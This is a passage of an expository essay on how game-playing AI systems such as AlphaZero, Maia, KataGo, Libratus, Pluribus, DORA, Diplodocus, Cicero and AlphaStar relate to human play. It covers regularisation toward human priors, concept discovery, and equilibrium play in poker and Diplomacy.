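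McGrath and colleagues also warn that the two histories are not strictly comparable. The human games come mostly from fairly expert players and reflect what many people learned collectively, while AlphaZero's record follows a single player and includes its games as a beginner.

AlphaZero's opening policy was close to random for the first 25,000 training steps, then narrowed quickly. It soon adopted 1.e4 and 1.d4, and the shift to 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of its training. The combined probability of four replies to 1.e4, all familiar to human players, rose from 20 per cent to 80 per cent by about step 60,000.

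AlphaZero also abandoned at least one well-known human move. After 1.e4 e5, it briefly favoured pushing the queen's pawn two squares, then switched to the knight move 2.Nf3. Giving up a human move need not make a program's play less human, because the replacement may be just as familiar.

### The same method, different openings

The differences between training runs are clearest in the Ruy Lopez, an opening that people have studied intensively. After White's third move, Black has two main replies, which many experts consider equally good. One is to attack White's bishop with a pawn (3...a6). The other is to bring out a second knight (3...Nf6), which players call the Berlin defence. AlphaZero's policy gave them these probabilities after a million steps:

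| Training run | Berlin defence (3...Nf6) | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each run settled firmly on one reply, although the only planned difference between the runs was the random seed. For many years players considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, championed it. Compared with players from before that change, the second and third runs, which chose the Berlin, would have looked much less human than the other two.

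Each of the four runs clearly favoured either the Berlin defence or 3...a6, but averaging them gives about 49 per cent for the Berlin and 45 per cent for 3...a6, which hides those preferences. Human statistics can mislead in the same way because they combine many people with fixed habits. A single engine may therefore play with less variety than people as a group and still be no more rigid than one person.

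### Piece values and other human concepts

By convention, a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's value estimate reflected anything similar. They counted how many more pieces of each type one side had and looked for the weights that best predicted the estimate:

predicted value = tanh(constant + sum over piece types of weight × difference in number)

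The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's value estimate. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 training steps, these values were close to the conventional ones.

The weights are averages over many positions, so they are consistent with AlphaZero's reputation for long-term sacrifices. A network can value a queen at about nine pawns on average and still rate a particular position without its queen as winning. The agreement probably reflects the game itself, since a queen is more useful than a knight whoever is playing.

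The network also learned more complex human ideas. McGrath and colleagues took concepts such as king safety, mostly from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, and tested whether a simple linear formula could calculate them from the network's internal activity. From about training step 64,000, such a formula accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Material mattered to AlphaZero's value estimate early on, while king safety and mobility became important mainly after step 32,000.

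For some concepts, the match with Stockfish later weakened. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's and then less so. After about 100,000 steps, the formula also became worse at predicting Stockfish's material score from the network's later layers. AlphaZero may have come to evaluate threats and material differently from the people who wrote Stockfish. But the network could also have kept the same information in a form that a linear formula can't detect, or used it in earlier layers and then discarded it.

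Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero by studying games between them. The version at 16,000 training steps valued pieces only crudely, and the version at 32,000 no longer did. At 64,000 steps, AlphaZero made long-term sacrifices that the 32,000-step version underestimated. The stronger version at 128,000 steps sometimes accepted these sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material, so at least some of them were unsound.

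### Ideas missing from human games

The best evidence that AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023). In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human games did not seem to contain, then tested whether top grandmasters could learn them.

They began with two late versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and selected positions where the two policies preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, v, that could explain the choice:

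v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the lines

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line, z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one, and v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Of the directions that satisfied this condition, Schut and colleagues chose one that used as little of the network as possible. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

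Many of these directions would have been meaningless or already familiar to people, so each had to pass two filters. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. Before training, this version chose the stronger version's move in less than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. It studied some of those positions and then had to find the right moves in others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

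The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

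This filter only compares how well the two sets of games represent a concept, so a concept that passes it may still appear in human play. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced activity with 8,269 independent dimensions and the human games produced activity with 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent. Some of that difference could arise because the network had trained only on AlphaZero's games.

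Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts. Each first attempted a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A later version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the results.

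| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the numbers are small and no comparison group practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, or that the first may simply have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves.

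Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the positions, even though these had been selected to illustrate ideas missing from human games.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but combining them for a long-term advantage was surprising. A grandmaster who studied this concept called another of AlphaZero's plans "not natural".

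### Fewer options, some of them unfamiliar

AlphaZero's policy for chess openings was at its widest before training, when it was as likely to choose a terrible first move as 1.e4. In Go, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was a poor one after 10 hours of training, a standard one after 47 hours and a new one later. Its play was unfamiliar to humans early in training because it was bad, and again late in training, probably because it had found better moves.

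The fall in entropy doesn't prove that strength always narrows a policy. If a program starts at the highest possible entropy, its entropy can only fall, whereas human players started with a single favourite move and had room to widen their choices. But narrowing also helped AlphaZero get stronger. McGrath and colleagues explain that the search can look further ahead once the network has learned to discard the least promising moves. Spread evenly over 20 moves at every turn, 800 simulations would reach only a little over two turns ahead, but with three moves at every turn they would reach about six.

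Schut and colleagues found some unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero's late training, but their results don't show how common such ideas were. They searched only positions where two strong versions disagreed, then filtered out most of what they found. The full set of disagreements, before filtering, could test more directly whether AlphaZero was moving away from human play at that stage of its training. A higher average surprisal for the stronger version's moves than for the weaker version's would mean that it was.

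## Experiments that tie strong play to human habits

AlphaZero trained only to win, so its games can't show whether it could have become just as strong while playing more like humans. Other researchers have built programs with an adjustable bias towards human moves. If greater strength always made play less human, then whenever weakening this bias made a program stronger, its moves would also match human moves less often.

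### Search with a human prior

Jacob and colleagues kept the usual tree search but used a model of human play as its prior. The penalty that Grill and colleagues described then applies to departures from human habits instead of the program's own. They ran 50 simulations per move, which makes the penalty weight λ about c ÷ 7, where c is the constant that scales the prior's influence in the selection rule. The search reproduces the human model's preferences when c is very large and relies only on the value estimates when c is near zero.

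Suppose the human model gives two moves probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and the less popular move has a winning chance 5 percentage points higher. According to Grill and colleagues' formula, that move gets 32 per cent of the visits when c is 10, 47 per cent when c is 1 and 63 per cent when c is 0.5. The program would choose it only at the last of these three settings.

In chess, Jacob and colleagues used three versions of Maia and tested each on players at the level it imitates. In Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. To measure strength, they ran 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it.

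| c | Match, chess 1100 | Match, chess 1500 | Match, chess 1900 | Match, Go professionals | Win rate, chess (Maia 1900) | Win rate, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
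| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

With c at 1, search made Maia 1900 about 430 Elo points stronger and the Go network about 500 points stronger, and both matched slightly more human moves than they had without search. Lowering c to 0.5 added only another 60 to 75 Elo points and cut the match rates by 1.4 percentage points in chess and 1.0 in Go, to below the level without search. Greater strength therefore reduced human-likeness only after search had already made both networks much stronger.

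These Elo figures are rough because they come from games against a single weak opponent. Both sides also picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, which could have made the network without search blunder unusually often. But when both sides kept much closer to their top choices, the network with search still won 93 per cent of the chess games and 94 per cent of the Go games with c at 1.

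The match rate depends only on the program's first choice, so Jacob and colleagues also measured the probability the program gave to the moves people played. For 1900-rated chess players, the average surprisal of those moves fell from 2.08 bits without search to 2.05 with c at 2, then rose to 2.21 with c at 0.5 (converted to bits assuming the paper used natural logarithms). By this measure too, moderate search made the program slightly better at predicting human moves.

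### Strength that people already had

Maia 1900 is hundreds of Elo points weaker than the players it imitates, except in very fast games. It has learned which moves those players find natural, but it doesn't calculate, so it can choose a natural-looking move that loses a piece. Search corrects some of these mistakes, so much of the strength it adds is strength the human players already had.

Search may have helped less with weaker players because the models imitating them didn't need extra strength. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest versions of Maia appear to play better than the people they imitate when they choose their likeliest moves, because averaging over many players cancels out individual mistakes. Search raised the match rate for 1100-rated players by at most 0.2 points, and lowered it by 3.7 points when c was 0.5.

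For 1900-rated players, search also helped more in slower games. With the best setting, it improved the match rate by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points (give or take about half a point) in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. People calculate more when they have time to, so a program that calculates becomes a better model of them. Carlson's work is also consistent with this, since Stockfish's scores helped most with the strongest players.

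A search of 50 simulations has little chance of finding a very unusual move. In these experiments, untried moves started at the average value of the tried ones, so the search would take about 50 simulations to first try a move with a prior of 2 per cent. The programs must therefore have become stronger mostly by choosing better among moves that people commonly play. They could not have found a move to which the human model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, however good it was.

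### Why search made Maia less human

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found the opposite. When they added ten simulations of ordinary tree search to Maia, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 points, and running more simulations made no difference. They therefore designed Maia to choose moves without search.

Jacob and colleagues point out that this test used a standard engine's search settings. Developers choose those settings for playing strength, so the penalty for leaving the human prior could be too weak for imitation. This is plausible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A shorter search has a stronger pull towards the prior, so with ten simulations c would have to be only about 0.2 to match the weakest pull that Jacob and colleagues tried, and even that pull lowered their score by no more than 3.7 points.

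A different source of value estimates is unlikely to be the cause, because both teams appear to have used estimates Maia learned from human games. The value assumed for untried moves could matter more. If it is too high, ten simulations may each try a different move, making the final choice almost arbitrary. That would explain why such a short search did so much damage, but not why longer searches did no better.

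The players' skill level accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested players rated between 1100 and 1900, and Jacob and colleagues found that search helps least, or does harm, at the lower end of that range. But their results also differ for players rated near 1900, so skill level can't explain the whole difference.

### Allie and predicted thinking time

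People think longer about some moves than others. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used this variation to decide how long their program, Allie, should search. They trained a network on 91 million blitz games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would spend on it and the game's result. Allie's tree search uses this network as its prior, and its value estimates also come only from human games.

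The number of simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50 per move, so Allie searches very little when a person would probably move at once and more when a person would stop to think. Zhang and colleagues compared this version with one that always ran 50 simulations and one that didn't search at all. All three adjusted their play to the opponent's rating.

| Version of Allie | Match rate | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
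|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 simulations every move | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search set by predicted thinking time | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

The performance ratings come from a study of 7,483 online games with 2,412 people. Against the strongest opponents, search guided by thinking time added almost 400 rating points. The match rate rose by 0.2 points, and with a margin of error of 0.1 on each figure, it clearly did not fall. For players rated 2300 and above, the version with this search predicted moves better than the version without search.

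The two versions with search averaged the same number of simulations, so the 210-point difference between them against 2500-rated players comes from when they searched. Allie became stronger without examining more positions overall or becoming less human by this measure.

Allie's results also complicate the explanation for Maia's decline. Zhang and colleagues took their search settings from AlphaZero, an engine built for strength, but Allie's match rate held up, so standard settings evidently don't always make a model of human play less humanlike.

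However, Zhang and colleagues calculated Allie's match rates on positions from human games across all levels, while its performance rating came from its own games. Several opponents complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although its match rate was highest near the end of games. A rating of 2500 isn't superhuman either, though only about 0.4 per cent of Lichess players reach it. Like the programs that Jacob and colleagues tested, Allie recovered strength that some people already have.

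A better human model has since improved prediction by more than search did. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1 per cent of players' moves without search on the test positions that Zhang and colleagues had used, with a network less than a quarter the size of Allie's. Search is therefore not necessary for predicting the average online player well, though Carlson's results suggest it may still help with experts.

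### KataGo's human network

KataGo allows something closer to a test at the superhuman level because it can combine a model of human play with a search that is already superhuman. Like other imitators of Go players, the human model matches somewhere between 52 and 59 per cent of human moves without search. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the notes for the model's July 2024 release, compares its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warns that the predictions become less accurate at high amateur ranks.

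The official guide, KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, explains how to get stronger play in a human style. About half of the simulations go to moves that people are likely to choose, so that the main network evaluates them properly. The program then picks a move at random, giving each one a weight of

human probability × exp(utility ÷ 0.5)

Utility combines the chance of winning with the expected score, and 0.5 units are worth roughly 25 percentage points of winning chance. If one move's utility is 0.5 lower than another's, its weight relative to the other falls to 37 per cent of what the human probabilities alone would give. A divisor smaller than 0.5 gives move quality more influence relative to human habit.

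This is also a form of regularised search, with the arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite order. Jacob and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty in the board game Diplomacy. In tree search, the pull towards the prior weakens as the search gets longer, but here the divisor keeps it constant. KataGo can therefore search long enough to identify the best move with near certainty and still favour one that people would play.

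The divisor determines whether a very unusual move has any chance of being played. For example, the human model might give the usual move a probability of 60 per cent and another move 1 in 10,000, Google's estimate for Move 37.

| Divisor | Utility advantage the rare move needs for equal weight | Equivalent in winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | About 22 percentage points |
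| 0.01 | 0.09 | About 4 percentage points |

Differences in winning chances alone can't produce the first row, because a certain win is worth only about 2 units more than a certain loss. Wu found that Move 37 and its alternatives had nearly the same evaluation. A program with the recommended divisor would therefore almost never play a move like it, and would lose very little by not doing so.

### The cost at the superhuman level

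One of KataGo's example configurations blends the human model with a strong search. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* describes its play as "possibly mildly-superhuman" with a noticeable bias towards human style. If so, a program can play at or above the level of the best professionals and still keep some human habits. But the developers give no Elo rating or match rate for this configuration, so we can't tell from the description how human its play is or how much weaker it is than unrestricted KataGo.

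None of these experiments measures how much strength a superhuman system loses when researchers keep its play similar to that of humans. Jacob and colleagues tested their programs only against networks without search, and Allie's best performance was around 2500. To measure the loss, researchers could run a superhuman engine with several penalty weights and record its Elo rating and the average surprisal of its moves at each weight.

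Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, from strong amateur to superhuman level, which matched about 35, 43 and 43 per cent of professionals' moves. Their own program, with a human prior and 50 simulations, matched up to 58.5 per cent. Superhuman strength probably requires a much smaller gap than the roughly 15 points between that program and the strongest KataGo network, since self-play doesn't teach a program which of several equally good moves people prefer.

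Carlson's chess data suggest where a program would most need to depart from typical human play. Among players rated above 2800, Stockfish's scores reduced surprisal most, by 41 per cent, in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player avoided it. A program could avoid large mistakes and otherwise play very typical moves by choosing Maia-3's most likely move and using Stockfish to replace it only when it is a serious mistake.

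It is unclear whether such a program would be superhuman, because many small errors can add up to a lost game. To correct those errors, it would have to depart from the human favourite more often, though not necessarily with moves that people would find strange. Players rated above 2500 often choose a move other than the model's favourite, usually another of its top five. A superhuman program could depart from the favourite just as often and still look like a strong human player, if the better moves are usually among those such players already consider.

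## Poker, Diplomacy and StarCraft

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, StarCraft players see only part of the map, and Diplomacy's seven players need each other's help. These differences affect how much a program gains or loses by ignoring human habits.

### Why two-player games are a special case

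A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, unless the rules favour the opponent. A program that finds such a strategy can therefore avoid losing to people on average without knowing anything about how they play.

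Hidden information makes a good strategy harder to find. A chess program can look for the single best move, but a poker player also has to bluff, because observant opponents will fold every time if the player bets only with the best hands. The value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, so strong poker programs choose their actions at random, with carefully calculated probabilities. Their style shows mostly in how often they do things that people also do, and less in single moves like AlphaGo's Move 37.

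With three or more players, equilibrium play is no longer safe, even if gains and losses still add up to zero. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and try to be as far from each other as possible. With three players, any arrangement with equal gaps is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose one player picks 0 degrees, expecting the others at 120 and 240. Another picks 60, expecting the others at 180 and 300, and the third picks 120, expecting the others at 0 and 240. Each has followed an equilibrium, but they end up crowded into a third of the ring. To do well, a player has to know which equilibrium the others have in mind.

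### Libratus and very large bets

In Texas hold'em, players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, they can bet any amount up to all their chips. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, plays this version against a single opponent.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top poker specialists over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money for the humans. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per 100 hands. It beat each of the four individually, and a result this good would occur by luck about twice in 10,000 such matches.

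Libratus learned without human games. It played simulated hands against itself and calculated how much better or worse each alternative to its decisions would have done. It added up these differences for each action, a total called regret, and chose actions with higher regret more often in later hands. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies this method produces approaches an equilibrium.

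Libratus's best-known habit was the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about inventive AI systems, notes that these aggressive overbets were not part of top-level play at the time.

A simplified game shows why such bets can make sense. Suppose that on the last round a player is equally likely to have the best possible hand or a worthless one, and the opponent has something in between. The opponent can only call or fold. At equilibrium, the player always bets with the best hand and bluffs just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by calling.

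| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of all bets | Player's average winnings, as a share of the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 75% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 83% |
| Ten times the pot | 48% | 95% |

Larger bets win more because they let the player bluff more often. In a real hand, the opponent may also hold very strong cards, which makes a huge bet riskier. Even so, overbets can be the right choice for reasons unrelated to human habits, and Libratus could find them without being designed to play unusually.

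Brown and Sandholm gave Libratus a short list of bet sizes to consider, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier poker programs had often used. An optimisation algorithm chose some of the sizes for early in the hand. Like AlphaZero, Libratus played in ways people didn't expect while examining only a small part of what the rules allowed.

During the match, the professionals explored options that Libratus had not considered by betting amounts that were not on its list. Early in a hand, Libratus normally treated such a bet as if it were a nearby amount on the list. Each night, it calculated proper responses to some of the bet sizes that the humans had used most in the first round of betting.

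### What Pluribus kept and what it changed

Pluribus, by the same researchers, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It also learned entirely from self-play, and its strategy does not adapt to its opponents. The researchers tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

| Format | Professionals who took part | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
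| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13, in changing groups | 10,000 | 4.8 big blinds, standard error 2.5 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 2, playing separately | 10,000 | 3.2 big blinds, standard error 1.5 |

These figures are statistically corrected to remove some of the effect of luck. The first format is the harder test of whether a program can ignore human conventions, because all the other players are human. Pluribus probably had an advantage in that format, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain because the standard error is about half the win rate.

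As Pluribus improved, it became more like a human professional in its use of limping, which means entering a pot by just matching the big blind instead of raising. Players generally consider limping a mistake, except from the small blind, where a player has already put in half the required amount and so can call for less. Pluribus tried limping early in its training but gradually gave it up except in that position, confirming the conventional wisdom.

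Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player calls at the end of one round and then bets first in the next. This usually means betting into the opponent who had been the aggressor, and players traditionally regard it as weak. Brown and Sandholm don't say how often Pluribus did it, and two habits are too few to show whether its play as a whole moved towards or away from human play during training.

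Smithsonian Magazine also mentions Pluribus's unusual bet sizes and quotes Darren Elias, one of the professionals, on its ability to mix strategies at random. Elias said that humans try to do this too, but that most can't do it consistently. Pluribus seemed different partly because it was more accurate at something human players also try to do.

Like Libratus, Pluribus made its surprising choices from a short list of bet sizes. The rules allowed any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considered at most 14 sizes at a time.

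In a 2019 Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Brown said that some of Pluribus's strategies might change how professionals play. Professionals were already studying with solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies for situations the user chooses. Solvers have since become standard in professional training, and overbets and carefully mixed strategies are now common at the top level. A program that played like Libratus would therefore look less strange to professionals today than Libratus did in 2017.

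### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe before 1914. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Because the sides start roughly equal, a player can rarely get far without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

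In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA without any human games. They began with a two-player version, France against Austria, and invited top players to practise against DORA before playing official games. Five took part, including the highest-ranked player on a popular Diplomacy site. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side to play. It averaged 87 per cent over all 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

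An earlier version of DORA moved a French army next to Austria's supply centres and rated the army safe, missing a threat that human opponents soon found. Out of more than four million legal actions for Austria, two would dislodge the army and cut off its retreat to the east. The program could evaluate only about 1,000 actions in such a position during training, so it had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one of the two by random sampling. Because random actions were almost always useless, Bakhtin and colleagues had the program try small changes to actions it already rated highly. With this change, the final DORA found the right move.

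In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA played against SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. Each game had one copy of one program and six copies of the other. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3 per cent on average.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
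| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program trained from a human starting point | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program trained from a human starting point | DORA | 3.2% |

In Diplomacy, DORA scored below average among human-like players, but SearchBot, a human-like player, did terribly against six copies of DORA. If DORA were simply weak, SearchBot should have won easily. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA learned to play well within an equilibrium very different from the one people use.

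The two versions of DORA also did badly against each other, although they differed only in their random seed. In Diplomacy, a support order is useless unless it exactly matches the move it is meant to support. AlphaZero's training runs also settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but this did no harm because no chess move depends on the opponent's cooperation.

Suppose two allies can attack a neighbour from the north or the south, and the attack works only if both choose the same direction. If human allies choose north 90 per cent of the time, a program that always chooses south will succeed in only 10 per cent of its attacks. South would be the better choice only if a successful southern attack were worth more than nine times as much as a northern one. A program could therefore lose by following a plan that would beat the human one if its ally followed it too.

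Longer training made the problem worse. The program with a human starting point scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. Its candidate moves came from a fixed model of human play throughout training. When Bakhtin and colleagues let training change the candidates too, the program scored 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3 per cent with fixed candidates.

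### Diplodocus and Cicero

The same group then tried to improve on human play while staying close to it. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues describe Diplodocus, whose search penalises departures from a model of human play. When planning, it treats the penalty as varying between players, so that some stick more closely to human habits than others. It uses the smallest of these penalties for its own moves, except on the first turn, and so models other players as playing more like humans than it does.

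The researchers ran a tournament of 200 anonymous games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 players, human or program, who played at least five games.

| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a larger penalty | 27% | 1 |
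| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a smaller penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To beat a fixed model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The second-ranked participant was a human who averaged 25 per cent over 13 games. The standard errors were 4 points for each version of Diplodocus and 6 for this player, so the results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Its lead over DORA is much clearer.

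DORA ignored human conventions and still scored 13 per cent, close to what an average player would get. But the same general method had beaten the world's best players in the two-player version. Some of the difference may come from training, because Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network for the seven-player game to save computing time.

They also tracked how well each program's policy predicted human moves during training. Without the penalty, DORA and a similar program that had started from human play both moved further from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves accurately while its scores improved. The match rates for ELF OpenGo and Leela did not show a drift away from human play like the one in DORA and the similar program. That drift did not make the programs stronger against human-like opponents, and Diplodocus-High, which stayed closer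 to human play, did far better.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and a version of it as the most human-like, and two chose the same version for both. One criticised DORA for misjudging how people would respond, including their desire for revenge. In one game, DORA repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack.

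The experts thought BRBot's tactics were reasonable, but two described its offers of support as random or nonsensical. One noted that it signalled friendship to every player at once, so the signals were uninformative. Training against a model of human play taught BRBot to exploit people's mistakes, but it apparently didn't learn to be a convincing ally.

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Self-play alone could hardly have taught it to negotiate in English because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, programs that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not invent the language. Cicero combined a language model trained on messages from human games with a planning method that, like Diplodocus's, kept its strategy close to human play. In 40 anonymous online games against 82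 people, its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than twice its opponents' average. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

### AlphaStar

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They can see only the parts of the map near their own units. Serious matches usually have two players, so nobody needs an ally. A player has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps in a game. DeepMind's program AlphaStar relied heavily on human examples to cope with this complexity.

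*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar learned to play. It first imitated roughly the top fifth of players, using 971,000 recorded games. It then played against a changing league of other programs, some of which trained only to find its weaknesses. Throughout this second stage, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those it had learned by imitation. In some games, it also received a reward for building the same things in the same order as a particular human player.

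The researchers repeated the training on a smaller scale, leaving out different uses of human data.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing is rated zero and the easiest opponent built into the game is rated 418, so AlphaStar could barely play without human data. The penalty for departing from human play added 380 points, far more than reinforcement learning had gained without it, so staying closer to human play made AlphaStar much stronger.

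The reason differs from the one in Diplomacy. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually lose if it tries a few aircraft without knowing how to use them, so it learns to avoid aircraft. Discovering that aircraft can win would take a long and precise sequence of actions. The program learns from human games that such strategies exist, and the penalty stops it from forgetting them. With much more training or a better way of exploring, it might not need this help.

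Programs for other games with hidden information seem to need human data less. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the board game Stratego from scratch, although each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a simpler real-time strategy game, trained by plain self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

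The full version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the official StarCraft server, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's factions, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The version trained only to imitate people was rated above 84 per cent. Since opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, these games don't show how it would do against someone who had studied its weaknesses.

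Professionals disagreed about how human AlphaStar seemed. An early version won two matches 5–0 in December 2018. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, one of the losing players, Grzegorz Komincz, said it had "a very human style of gameplay". The other, Dario Wünsch, said it used strategies he had not thought of. In training, it learned to build more workers at a base than players normally would, to strengthen its economy.

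By October, Diego Schwimer, another professional, was calling its play "unimaginably unusual" in a DeepMind post about the later version, and he attributed this to the league training. These comments are weak evidence, because DeepMind chose which ones to publish and both Wünsch and Schwimer had advised the project. Still, they suggest that a system penalized for departing from human play can surprise human players. The penalty applies to individual actions, and small departures may add up to an unfamiliar strategy over thousands of actions.

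AlphaStar's play also became more conventional in one respect during training. Early in the league, the programs favoured risky surprise attacks, which players call "cheesy". They dropped these as training went on, much as Pluribus dropped limping. Human players had also abandoned earlier favourite strategies over the years.

### When ignoring convention pays

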